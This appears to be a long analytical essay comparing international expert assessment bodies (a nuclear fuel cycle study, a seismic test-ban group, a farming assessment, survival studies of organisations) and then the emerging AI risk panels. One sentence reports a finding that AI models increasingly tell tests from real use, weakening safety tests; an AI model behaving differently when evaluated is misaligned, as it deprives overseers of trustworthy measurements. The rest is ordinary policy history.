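Forty countries came to the opening conference in Washington in October 1977, and 66 had joined by the end. They included India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, none of which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Skjoldebrand, in *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*, gives the official account. He coordinated the technical contribution of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear plants. The participants agreed that the study was "not a negotiation" and that nobody would be committed to its results. Countries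 volunteered to chair the eight working groups:

| Working group | Co-chairs |
|---|---|
| Fuel and heavy water supply | Canada, Egypt, India |
| Enrichment | France, Iran, West Germany |
| Long-term guarantees of supply | Australia, Philippines, Switzerland |
| Reprocessing and plutonium | Britain, Japan |
| Fast breeder reactors | Belgium, Italy, Soviet Union |
| Storage of used fuel | Argentina, Spain |
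| Waste | Finland, Netherlands, Sweden |
| Advanced fuel cycles and reactors | Romania, South Korea, United States |

An American law professor, Abram Chayes, chaired the committee that coordinated the groups. But two countries that intended to reprocess led the work on reprocessing, and countries with breeder programmes led the work on breeders. These countries could influence the outcome without distorting anything, because they organised the drafting and every group worked by consensus.

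INFCE was an enormous effort. Skjoldebrand counts 134 working group meetings and about 25,000 pages of reports. *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* (1980), an article in *Energy Policy*, counts 61 meetings, with 519 experts, so the two probably counted different things.

### Does any fuel cycle resist weapons use?

The working groups found no technical solution to proliferation. Hanrahan (1980) summarized their conclusions for his employer, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in *Summary of INFCE Overview Report*. The groups considered nine changes to the fuel or to the plants that handle it, such as never separating plutonium completely from uranium, or making fuel more radioactive so that it is harder to handle. They judged that such measures do a lot to prevent theft but have only a limited effect on proliferation. The difference makes sense because a government that owns the plant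 can use its own chemists to undo the change, while a thief has to take the material as it is. The groups put more trust in inspections, and possibly even more in institutional arrangements such as plants jointly owned by several countries.

They also declined to rank the fuel cycles. According to the European Commission's *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980), every cycle carried some risk, and none was in itself incompatible with preventing proliferation. The breeder group estimated that in the long term its own cycle posed no greater risk of diversion than a once-through cycle. One argument for this is that used fuel loses its protective radioactivity as it ages, so old stores become easier to exploit.

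The US Department of Energy ran a parallel study that did rank the cycles. It found the once-through cycle in ordinary reactors more resistant to proliferation than any cycle that uses pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium. This is the more natural reading of the physics, at least for the first decades, because a country without separated plutonium must take an extra, conspicuous step before it can build a bomb. But the department worked for a president who had already chosen the once-through cycle. The international groups faced pressure in the other direction, because the countries whose programmes would have ranked lowest had to agree to the text.

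Their forecasts had a similar weakness. The case for plutonium depended on uranium running short, and *Nuclear proliferation and nuclear power*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory review of both studies, calls that constraint the main force pushing countries towards riskier fuel cycles. INFCE, relying partly on national estimates, expected 850 to 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity outside the communist countries by 2000, while the US Department of Energy expected 550 to 750. Both forecasts were far too high, as the whole world had about 350 gigawatts that year. INFCE's higher forecast made breeders look more necessary than the US one did.

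The American view did gain ground on some points. The groups accepted that reusing plutonium in ordinary reactors would save little money at best, that countries could store used fuel safely, and that they could probably dispose of it without reprocessing. Smith told Carter in a 1979 memorandum that these views had become fairly widely accepted, largely because of INFCE and similar efforts. He also predicted "only modest results" overall and no technical fix.

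### What suppliers and buyers did next

The final conference met in Vienna in February 1980. The working groups presented their reports without dissenting views, although the delegates noted that members did not necessarily agree with every word. Within weeks both sides said the results supported them. The European Commission wrote that the results largely justified its policy of keeping plutonium recycling open. Hanrahan warned his commissioners that people were wrongly citing the reports as American endorsement of reprocessing, and drafted a reply that quoted Smith's statement that the United States could "prudently defer" any such commitment.

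None of the main reprocessing countries gave up its programme because of the study. Britain and France were building new plants, partly to sell the service abroad, and Japan had agreed to pay 27 per cent of the construction costs. The paper for Carter estimated that if every plan ran to schedule, Europe and Japan would have over 350 tonnes more plutonium by 2000 than their advanced reactors needed. If the plants kept having technical trouble, there might be little or no surplus.

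American influence was also shrinking. European companies were replacing American ones as suppliers to developing countries. Without new agreements, more than 70 per cent of European and Japanese used fuel would be outside American control by 2000. Smith had proposed in 1979 that the United States stop vetoing nuclear trade among the big industrial countries if they accepted better safeguards, and American policy later moved in that direction. In 1988 the United States gave Japan advance consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel for 30 years.

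Governments were slow to act on INFCE's ideas for new institutions. They never agreed on an international store for plutonium. An expert group was still considering shared enrichment and reprocessing plants when it wrote the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005). INFCE's working groups had also described a bank of reactor fuel for countries whose suppliers cut them off, and the IAEA received the first delivery for such a bank, in Kazakhstan, in 2019.

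INFCE probably did not start the programme to convert research reactors to low-enriched uranium, which is much less useful for weapons, although the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International calls it the programme's source. The US Department of Energy set up the programme at Argonne National Laboratory in 1978, two years before INFCE ended. At most, INFCE gave it international backing.

The European Commission credited INFCE with making the debate "less emotional", which seems fair. INFCE also seems to have let the allies postpone their quarrel for two years and then resume it better informed.

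### Telling explosions from earthquakes

A separate nuclear dispute was about whether anyone could enforce a ban on test explosions. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Underground tests shake the ground much as earthquakes do, and scientists could not yet tell the two apart reliably enough.

Governments had been arguing since the 1950s about how well nuclear tests could be detected. After its first fully contained underground test, in 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that no instrument had picked up the signal more than 400 kilometres away. When scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes this episode and a 1958 conference in Geneva, where experts considered a network of about 170 monitoring posts. The network would correctly identify 90 per cent of earthquakes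 as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have to check the rest on the spot. Soviet experts expected about 20 such cases a year and American experts about 100, a difference that mattered because many of the inspections would have been on Soviet territory.

Another expert meeting in 1973 convinced two Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, that one-off meetings would never settle the matter. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. The group was to specify an international network of seismic stations, the communication links between them, and the centres that would process their data. It did not have to say whether governments should ban nuclear tests.

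Governments chose the group's members, who came from both superpowers, their allies and non-aligned countries such as India and Egypt. Most were seismologists. The group reported directly to the disarmament conference but chose its own leaders. Swedes chaired it for all 20 years, and Frode Ringdal of Norway was its scientific secretary throughout. Besides reviewing existing knowledge, the group designed and tested a system, which assessment bodies don't normally do.

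Hardly any pending decision depended on the work of the Group of Scientific Experts. According to VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), there was "little or no political appetite" for a complete test ban when the group began. VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to check compliance with treaties, also calls the group the only multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War. That is an overstatement, since the group's parent conference was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons in the 1980s.

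The UN Centre also worked for years without a decision to inform, and it declined. The seismologists had an advantage because they could always build and test the next version of their network. Their governments and research institutes supplied the stations, and there were earthquakes to measure every day.

### The three technical tests

The group planned for stations to send a short description of every signal, with its arrival time and strength. If an event looked suspicious, a data centre could ask for the full recording, which was many times larger. In the late 1970s analysts read the measurements off paper by eye and sent them by telex over the world weather network at about 80 bits per second.

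1. In 1984 the group tried exchanging the short descriptions worldwide, mostly over the weather network.
2. In 1991 it exchanged full recordings as well, over faster links, and processed them at experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The traffic reached about 3 megabytes a day.
3. From January 1995 it ran a prototype of a single data centre, at Arlington, with more than 50 countries taking part. The plan called for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations. Before the prototype closed in February 2000, its analysts had catalogued 99,212 events.

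The tests relied mainly on natural earthquakes, so governments could take part without revealing much about their weapons. Politics still limited what the group could try. The Soviet Union did not propose a regular exchange of full recordings until August 1986, more than a year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who all worked at NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic institute, also date a new atmosphere in the group to his arrival.

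### From experiment to treaty

The conference in Geneva opened negotiations on a complete test ban in 1994 and instructed the negotiators to take the group's work into account, according to the text published by the Acronym Institute. They based the seismic part of the verification system largely on the group's results and added networks that detect sound in the oceans and the air and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

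The group had held its last meeting the month before. Its prototype kept running while a new organisation in Vienna built the permanent International Monitoring System, and by early 2002 engineers had moved the software across. Many of the group's members joined the Vienna staff or became delegates there. By late 2021 the organisation had certified 303 of the system's 337 planned facilities, and the network had detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

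The treaty has still not entered into force, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, when opponents argued, among other things, that small tests could still escape detection. So the group had worked out how to build a network, but not how much risk of cheating a government should accept. The treaty leaves a similar judgement to governments, since member states, not the staff in Vienna, decide whether an event was a violation.

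Most of the detailed history of the group comes from its own members, who had reason to think well of it, as did VERTIC, which hoped to copy it for nuclear disarmament. The negotiators' instructions and the transfer of the software are firmer evidence, and they show that the group shaped the monitoring system, though not that it brought about the treaty. The end of the Cold War did more to bring about the treaty, as did governments' 1995 promise, made when they extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, to finish a test ban by 1996. Without the group's 18 years of preparation, though, the negotiators would have struggled to agree on a global monitoring system in under three years.

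### An IPCC for farming

The World Bank and several UN agencies launched the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) after a UN summit in Johannesburg in 2002. Its promoters wanted it to do for farming what the IPCC had done for climate change, and its director, Robert Watson, had chaired the IPCC. The main work ran from 2005 to 2008.

The assessment's question was how agricultural knowledge and technology could reduce hunger and poverty, improve health and rural livelihoods, and protect the environment. GM crops were only one of many subjects, but most of the public argument was about them.

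Control of the assessment was shared unusually widely. Governments held half the seats on its 60-member bureau, and companies, farmers' organisations and campaign groups held the other half. According to ENN, an environmental news service, more than 400 scientists wrote the reports. *Monsanto, Syngenta withdraw from IAASTD*, published by Global Agriculture, a website that promotes the findings, puts the number involved at about 4,000, which may be a typing error for 400. More importantly, it reports that the companies had helped to choose the lead authors.

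IAASTD followed the IPCC's model, in which experts write the chapters and governments approve a summary. But nobody was negotiating a treaty on farm technology, and no government or agency had promised to make any decision when the reports came out.

### The companies leave

Adam (2008) reported in the Guardian that Monsanto, Syngenta and BASF had resigned from the project after a draft highlighted the risks of GM crops and warned that they could cause problems for developing countries. Accounts differ on who left and when. Meunier (2008), in *Les semenciers se retirent de la lutte contre la faim*, reported that CropLife International, the industry's trade association, said the companies were worried about the project's direction and felt it had not taken proper account of their contributions.

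The companies thought the draft unbalanced, and they had some evidence for this. Several studies had by then found that small farmers in India and China earned more by growing insect-resistant GM cotton, though the gains varied a good deal by place and year. But Watson said that much more research was needed to establish whether GM crops offered any benefits and whether they harmed health or the environment.

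Nature's editorial *Deserting the hungry?* (2008) sided with the assessment. It called the companies wrong to withdraw and argued that most agricultural scientists already accepted that biotechnology could not reduce hunger by itself. Its example was a UN-commissioned report on halving hunger, which did not include expanding biotechnology among its seven main recommendations even though one of its writers, Florence Wambugu of Kenya, was a leading advocate of GM crops in Africa. Nature did not oppose biotechnology, so its support counts for more than that of campaign groups. But the editorial defended a weaker claim than Watson's. Someone can accept that GM crops will not end hunger alone and still think the evidence of their benefits was better than he allowed.

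Some defenders of the report thought the companies should never have been there. *How the science media failed the IAASTD*, from GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops, compares their usefulness to that of Exxon at the IPCC. The ozone treaty's technology panel is a strong counterexample, but its companies had conflicting interests and faced a binding cut. The GM seed companies all wanted much the same answer, and no rule was going to force them to change their products. They had little to lose by leaving, and doing so gave them a way to discredit a report they expected to dislike.

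### Three governments decline to approve

According to SourceWatch's *International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science, and Technology for Development*, 58 governments approved the global report at the final meeting in April 2008. Australia, Canada and the United States did not fully approve it, although they called the assessment a "valuable and important contribution". The acknowledgements in the IAASTD synthesis report show that all three had helped to pay for the assessment.

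Global Agriculture's *About the IAASTD Report* attributes the three governments' refusal to the report's criticism of genetic engineering, its comparison of industrial agriculture with small farms, and its treatment of trade. This fits the governments' interests, since all three countries export a great deal of food and grew GM crops, but the explanation comes from the report's defenders, not from the governments.

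Defenders can fairly call 58 approvals out of 61 a large majority. Critics can reply that the three governments that did not approve ran some of the world's largest agricultural research and export systems, so any change in the direction of farm research would have needed their support. Other governments also entered reservations on individual passages. Recording objections this way kept a few governments from blocking publication, but it also let them ignore the result.

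There was little follow-up to the *International Assessment of Agricultural Science and Technology for Development* (IAASTD). Its entry in the catalogue of earlier assessments kept by IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, records no independent review of its effect on policy. The secretariat simply expected people to use the documents "in ways that they find useful". The entry dates from soon after publication, so it does not rule out later influence, but no second assessment followed. In 2009 governments gave the UN's Committee on World Food Security a standing panel of experts, which has since covered many of the same topics, though it is unclear how much IAASTD contributed to this.

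### Comparing the three

The fuel cycle evaluation was the most clearly tied to a pending decision, but it asked governments to judge one another's energy programmes and gave each a say in the wording, so both sides could quote its conclusions in their favour. The seismologists' work was not tied to a pending decision for most of their 20 years. But they could test whether a network located earthquakes, and neither superpower conceded anything about a test ban by helping to find out. IAASTD had no pending decision to inform, and its question mixed evidence about crops with disagreements over what kind of farming the world should have. It was also the easiest to abandon, because the companies and the three governments could leave without losing anything they needed. The comparison suggests that rivals can assess a technology together if the question is narrow enough for them to answer without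 conceding their positions in the dispute. But seismology may just have been an easier subject, and one success is limited evidence.

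## What explains which bodies last and which shape policy?

The fuel cycle study, the seismologists and the farming assessment differed in so many ways that comparing the three can only suggest an explanation. Researchers have studied many more cases, but scholars of environmental assessment ask why some reports influence decisions, while scholars of international relations ask why some organisations outlast others. These questions may have different answers. Congress closed OTA even though legislators of both parties respected it, and the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which replaced the UN Centre's committees, has met for more than thirty years with little visible effect on policy.

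### Influence on whom?

The idea that an assessment needs credibility, relevance and legitimacy comes from the Global Environmental Assessment project, which Harvard ran from the 1990s with several other universities and an institute in Austria. Its researchers wrote case histories on subjects including acid rain in Europe, sea level rise in Maine and climate forecasts in Zimbabwe, and looked for patterns across them.

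Each audience judges the three qualities for itself. According to Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Information as Influence*, organisers influence those judgements through their rules on who takes part, how the report frames the problem and what it covers. For example, the US Department of Energy rejected the 1985 Villach report on climate because of who had written it.

The project made its claim in a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, an assessment must reach some minimum on all three qualities to be influential. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) makes the weaker claim that efforts to put science to use are "more likely to be effective" if they raise all three together. A single influential report that lacked one of the qualities would refute the strong claim but not the weak one, which could hold despite many exceptions.

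OTA's 1988 report on missile defence looks like such an exception. Many Republicans thought OTA's work on the subject was partisan, so it lacked legitimacy for them, but Democrats still used the report to argue for scaling the programme back. The first IPCC report had a similar problem with developing countries, few of which had taken part, but governments still signed a climate treaty two years later. The strong claim can fit both cases if the three qualities only need to hold for the people who make the decision. That is a sensible change, but then nobody can apply the theory without first knowing who will decide.

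The IPCC is the theory's most famous case, but it is also a weaker test than it seems, because Agrawala wrote one of the best accounts of the panel's history as a fellow of the Harvard project that produced the theory.

The theory also doesn't predict when governments will want an assessment. A pending decision creates an opening for one, but governments can decide without it. For example, in the 1990s they negotiated the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the safety of trade in living GM organisms. They called for the best available scientific information, but according to the National Research Council, nobody systematically reviewed what scientists knew, and much of the scientific input came from government delegates. Governments adopted the treaty and continued to disagree about what the safety studies meant.

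### Why international organisations end

In 1998 the scholar Susan Strange asked why international organisations never die. Most theories predicted that they would last, because they are expensive to set up, governments get used to them, and their staff defend their jobs. Three later studies counted how many had lasted.

*Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined whether economic organisations were still active. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni listed intergovernmental organisations from nearly two centuries and combined statistics with case histories of how some of them ended. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) used a smaller sample but collected more detail on each organisation's design.

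| Study | Sample | What had happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Gray | 70 economic organisations, 1948–2013 | About 52% alive, 38% "zombies", 10% dead |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 organisations founded 1815–2006 | 216 had ended by 2016, about two fifths |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 organisations, 1815–2014 | 89 still alive, 36 dead, 16 replaced, 9 absorbed into others |

The figures in the last two rows are closer than they look, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts replacements and mergers as endings. By that definition, 61 of the 150 organisations in Debre and Dijkstra's study had ended, which is also about two fifths. Only 24 per cent had ended without another body taking over their work. The UN Centre would count as an ending in the first study but as an absorption in the second.

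Gray's zombies are organisations that keep an office open and hold meetings but make little progress on what governments created them to do. To identify them, she estimated how much the members of each organisation would trade with one another given the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors. She counted an organisation as alive if its members met and traded at least that much, and as a zombie if they met but traded less. An organisation could also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting at the top level in 1994 and started again after the Arab Spring.

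Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay alive if their secretariats could act independently and attract good staff. She couldn't measure the quality of staff directly, so she used the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for living in the headquarters city. In her data this was zero for Brussels and 50 per cent for Freetown in Sierra Leone. The measure is clever but crude, because a city where diplomats need extra pay is often in a poor or violent region, where trade may be low for reasons unrelated to the secretariat. Gray allowed for members' income and for conflicts between them, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

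The other two studies used survival analysis, which estimates how much a feature raises or lowers an organisation's risk of ending in a given year, if it has lasted until then. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that endings peaked in the 1930s and 1940s, and that outside shocks such as wars and depressions were a leading immediate cause. These shocks were most likely to end organisations that were new, had few members or lacked a strong central structure. The risk of ending was highest in an organisation's first three decades and levelled off at about 50 years. Security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones.

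Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect from war between members, falling incomes or the spread of democracy. A secretariat of more than 50 people was the main protection against an organisation dying outright. By their estimates, it cut the yearly risk of death by about nine tenths in the period since 1945, and by about three quarters since 1815. Only four organisations of that size in the sample had died. Three, including the League of Nations, ended after upheavals on the scale of the Second World War. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, closed because its field was changing quickly and UNESCO was competing with it.

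So the two studies disagree less about shocks than their headline findings suggest. Shocks do kill organisations, but mostly small ones.

The finding about staff has two weaknesses. Governments give more staff to the organisations they value, so a large secretariat may be a sign of support rather than the reason for survival. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this and don't claim to settle it. Exact staff numbers were also missing for 50 of the 150 organisations, mostly ones that had ended. These were counted as small unless written sources suggested a sizeable staff, and that rule could explain some of the link between having a small staff and ending.

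Debre and Dijkstra also found that the flexibility to withdraw from or amend the founding treaty made no difference to an organisation's survival. This finding may be more useful to anyone designing a new body, because governments often bargain hard over such clauses so that the organisation can adapt. Majority voting was a partial exception, since organisations that used it were more likely to die in their first decade but less likely to do so later.

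### Do these findings apply to assessment bodies?

All three studies start from the same catalogue, which covers organisations with at least three member states and a permanent secretariat. It leaves out bodies created by existing organisations, including the IPCC, the ozone panels and the UN Centre, as well as OTA, which was not international. The findings can therefore only suggest what to expect of assessment bodies.

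Secretariat size is a poor guide to which bodies last. Congress closed OTA despite its staff of nearly 200, while the IPCC has lasted with a tiny secretariat. Experts employed by universities, weather services and other institutes around the world write the IPCC's reports, so most of the people with a stake in it are not on its payroll. An assessment body that uses outside experts can have many defenders without a large staff.

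The results on age and membership fit these bodies better. OTA, the UN Centre and the AGGG all ended within about 21 years of starting work, well inside the risky period. The IPCC and the ozone panels have the support of nearly every government and are almost 40 years old.

Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations were more likely to be replaced if they had weak powers and members who wanted different things, which fits the UN's science bodies especially well. According to the National Research Council, the UN set up a science committee, an expert advisory committee and a supporting office after a conference in 1963. It kept the task but replaced all three bodies in 1979, when it created the UN Centre, and replaced their successors in the early 1990s. Each version had little power, and rich and poor countries never agreed on what it was for.

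Gray's idea of a zombie also seems to describe the commission that came out of the last change, though she did not study it. It would be hard to tell when an assessment body has become a zombie, because there is no equivalent of trade to measure. In a recent policy brief for the UN University, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past, to tell life from stagnation, change, or decline and death. This would identify a body that was winding down, but it would miss a panel that published every report on time and had no readers.

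### Eight bodies and six factors

The histories of the older assessment bodies keep returning to six possible explanations:

- Scheduled decision: governments or legislators were due to decide something and expected to use the report.
- Paying sponsor: somebody provided enough money to do the work.
- Shared ownership: no single legislature, government or official could end the body.
- Narrow question: experts could answer it without first settling the political dispute.
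- Speed: the main results came within about two years.
- Powerful backer: the United States supported the body. For OTA, the nearest equivalent is the leadership of Congress.

| Body | Scheduled decision | Paying sponsor | Shared ownership | Narrow question | Speed | Powerful backer | Influence | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Until 1995 | Some | Closed |
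| Nuclear fuel cycle evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Little | Finished |
| UN Centre | No | No | No | No | No | No | None visible | Merged |
| AGGG | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Little | Lapsed |
| IPCC, first report | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Some | Still at work |
| Ozone panels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong | Still at work |
| Seismologists' group | From 1994 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Strong | Finished |
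| Farming assessment | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Little | Finished |

Several of these scores are debatable. The United States helped pay for the farming assessment but did not fully approve its report. OTA took one or two years per study, which legislators found slow, though it was quick by international standards. The IPCC had no scheduled decision to inform when it began, but the UN General Assembly soon asked it for possible elements of a treaty.

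The ozone panels had all six advantages and the UN Centre had none, so any one of the six could explain both outcomes. Bodies that had only some of the advantages are more useful for telling the factors apart.

### What separates the influential bodies

Speed does not explain which bodies shape policy. The seismologists took 20 years, and they largely designed the seismic part of the test ban's monitoring system. The AGGG's workshops proposed limits on warming 16 months after the group first met, but no government adopted them. Of OTA's reports on missile defence, the slowest had the clearest effect on policy.

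Money seems necessary for influence but not sufficient. The two bodies without it, the UN Centre and the AGGG, achieved little, but sponsors paid for the fuel cycle evaluation and the farming assessment, and neither of those changed much either. Shared ownership doesn't explain influence any better, because three of the four international bodies with little or no influence had it. The exception was the UN Centre.

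The effect of American support is harder to judge. No body on the list had much influence without at least some of it. But the fuel cycle evaluation had full support, because President Carter had proposed it, and it persuaded none of the main reprocessing countries to give up their programmes. The United States could also support a body without supporting what it found. It proposed the IPCC, then refused binding limits on emissions in 1992.

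The other two factors work best together. All four bodies with some influence had, at least in part, both a decision to inform and a question that experts could answer. The other four lacked at least one. The fuel cycle evaluation had decisions to inform, but its question amounted to judging its members' energy programmes. From the start, the seismologists had a question they could answer, but their work shaped a treaty only after negotiations opened in 1994.

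The rule's fit with all eight cases is somewhat suspect, because anyone scoring these bodies already knows what happened to them and may call a question narrow because the experts managed to answer it. Comparisons within a single body are better evidence, since the sponsor, the procedure and the political backing stay roughly the same. OTA's studies of the polygraph and of government computers led to action, while its study of drug prices, a much more contested subject, had little visible effect. Parson found that the ozone treaty's technology panel did weak work when companies thought they could block a decision. Both comparisons support the rule without relying on the scores in the table.

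### What separates the survivors

Three of the eight bodies finished their work and disbanded as planned, which leaves five cases for explaining why some bodies last. Of those five, the IPCC and the ozone panels survive, while OTA, the UN Centre and the AGGG do not.

Shared ownership explains a body's survival better than influence does, since OTA was influential and still closed. A new majority in Congress could close OTA, and a new Secretary-General could merge the UN Centre, while no single government can close the IPCC. The AGGG did not last despite having three sponsors, none of which would defend it. The British and German parliamentary offices have each lasted more than 35 years, even though each depends on one parliament. Shared ownership therefore seems to protect a body from a single hostile owner, but the body still needs an owner who wants the work done.

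Both survivors also serve a treaty's scheduled reviews. The Montreal Protocol requires governments to convene the ozone panels before each review of the limits, and the Paris Agreement's five-yearly stocktake gives governments a regular use for the IPCC's reports. By contrast, Congress could hold nearly all of its yearly votes on laws and budgets without hearing from OTA. A regular role in a treaty may matter more than a body's legal form, because governments couldn't abolish the ozone panels without changing how the treaty works. But it can't fully explain the survival of the IPCC, which had already lasted 27 years when governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

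An organisation can survive losing its most powerful backer. Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that some kinds of withdrawal speed an organisation's death, but that the exit of a regional hegemon, the dominant state in its region, can instead prompt reform or make the organisation more resilient. The United States left the IPCC in January 2026, and one year is too short to tell whether the panel is resilient or has begun a slow decline.

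### How much can eight cases show?

The table's eight rows can cover at most eight of the 64 possible combinations of six yes-or-no factors. The factors also tend to occur together, and no table can separate causes linked in this way. A government that expects to make a decision will usually pay for advice, choose a question it wants answered and support the body that answers it. The UN Centre's lack of money, for example, was closely connected to its lack of decisions to inform.

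Scholars have also written far more about successful bodies than about failures. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni complains that studies of why NATO outlived the Cold War rarely compare it with alliances that dissolved. Similarly, there are many histories of the IPCC, but most of what we know about the AGGG comes from people explaining how the IPCC replaced it. Other expert groups may have had clear questions, willing sponsors and decisions to inform, but be missing from the literature because nobody used their reports. If there were many such groups, the table would make these advantages look more reliable than they are.

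Most research on influence is also about the environment. The National Research Council noted in 2002 that the UN had an elaborate system for tracking environmental trends but did much less to monitor technology. One of the few exceptions it mentioned was work on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. So the strongest international evidence on technology assessment comes largely from one treaty, and the industry it regulated was unusually cooperative once the first limits were in place.

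Better evidence would require assessors to set out their aims before they start. According to *Evaluating the impacts of global environmental assessments*, there is no widely accepted procedure for comparing how well such assessments perform. The paper proposes a common set of measures and a "logic model", a diagram of how each activity is supposed to affect policy. If a panel published such a diagram at the outset, naming the decision it hoped to inform, outsiders would not have to infer its purpose from the outcome. They could later check whether the decision was made and whether anyone used the report.

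## Which bodies now assess AI risk for governments?

Since 2018 governments have tried several times to create an international body that would assess AI roughly as the IPCC assesses climate change. France and Canada proposed a panel that became a partnership for joint projects. Britain started the International AI Safety Report in 2023, and the UN General Assembly created the UN AI Panel in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. In 2026 the European Union appointed its own panel to help apply its AI law.

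| Body | Began work | Who chooses the experts | Who has the last word on the text | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | November 2023 | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | The chair and writers | Governments at the AI summits |
| UN AI Panel | March 2026 | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The 40 members | Governments at a yearly UN dialogue |
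| EU scientific panel | June 2026 | The European Commission | Its members | The Commission and national regulators |

### The panel that became a partnership

In June 2018, President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada called for an international study group on AI. That December, their governments announced a mandate for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the IPCC. Experts from universities, companies and campaign groups would pool what they knew and give governments a shared account of it.

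The plan needed support from the rest of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, and the United States objected. Officials in the first Trump administration argued that the panel would duplicate work at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that had adopted its own AI principles in May 2019. They also worried that it would lead to rules that held back American companies. In 1986, by contrast, American officials had insisted on an assessment of climate change run by governments.

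By the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, the project had a softer name, the Global Partnership on AI. The United States still resisted joining until May 2020, when its chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, presented membership as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI. Fifteen founding members launched the partnership in June 2020, with a secretariat at the OECD and centres of expertise in Montreal and Paris.

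The partnership's experts worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. They produced practical projects but never a regular assessment of AI as a whole, which had been the reason for copying the IPCC. The membership was also narrower than the IPCC's. Countries had to accept the OECD's principles to join, and China never did, so the partnership could not have given the two leading AI powers a common account of the evidence. In July 2024 its 29 members agreed to merge it with the OECD's AI work, forming a partnership of 44 countries under the old name. The merger dealt with the duplication that American officials had complained about five years earlier. By then Britain had started a different kind of assessment.

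### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration, and the British government announced that Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science. The report's task was narrower than the Franco-Canadian one. It would review existing research on what the most advanced general-purpose AI could do, what risks it carried and how developers could reduce them, but would not recommend policies.

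Bengio, the chair, recruits the writers. Each participating government, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, can nominate one person to an expert advisory panel, which comments on the scope and the drafts. Outside reviewers, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, also comment, but the writers do not need anyone's approval. DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition that Britain's science department published, gives the chair "ultimate responsibility" for the text. Where experts disagree, the writers can record the disagreement instead of cutting the passage.

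The first full edition showed the advantage of this arrangement. The writers finished on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than those in the draft, and Bengio added a chair's note about them before publication in January. An IPCC chair could not have added a new finding to an approved summary without returning to the governments.

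No government has accepted the findings of DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a drawback it shares with the work of any expert panel. A hundred experts contributed to it, including representatives nominated by 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations. It came out two weeks before a summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain, which had paid for the report, and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration. The summits have given the report an audience and a deadline, but they have not required governments to make any particular decision.

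The International AI Safety Report issued two short "key updates" between its main editions, in October and November 2025, because a yearly report had soon proved too slow. One covered new capabilities, especially in models that reason at length before answering, and their implications for risks such as help with biological weapons. The other covered safeguards and companies' own rules for managing risk.

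The second full edition appeared in February 2026, before a summit in New Delhi. One of its more important findings was that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes safety tests less reliable. The United States did not back this edition, Bengio confirmed to Time magazine, though he said American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The US withdrawal reduced the report's authority somewhat but could not delay or weaken the text.

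Only about 30 of the UN's 193 member states nominate members to the advisory panel, and one government runs the secretariat from its AI Security Institute, so developing countries had reason to want a body in which they had an equal say.

### How the UN created its panel

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a temporary group of advisers, which proposed a scientific panel and a global policy dialogue on AI. Governments agreed to both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the rules for them followed 11 months later.

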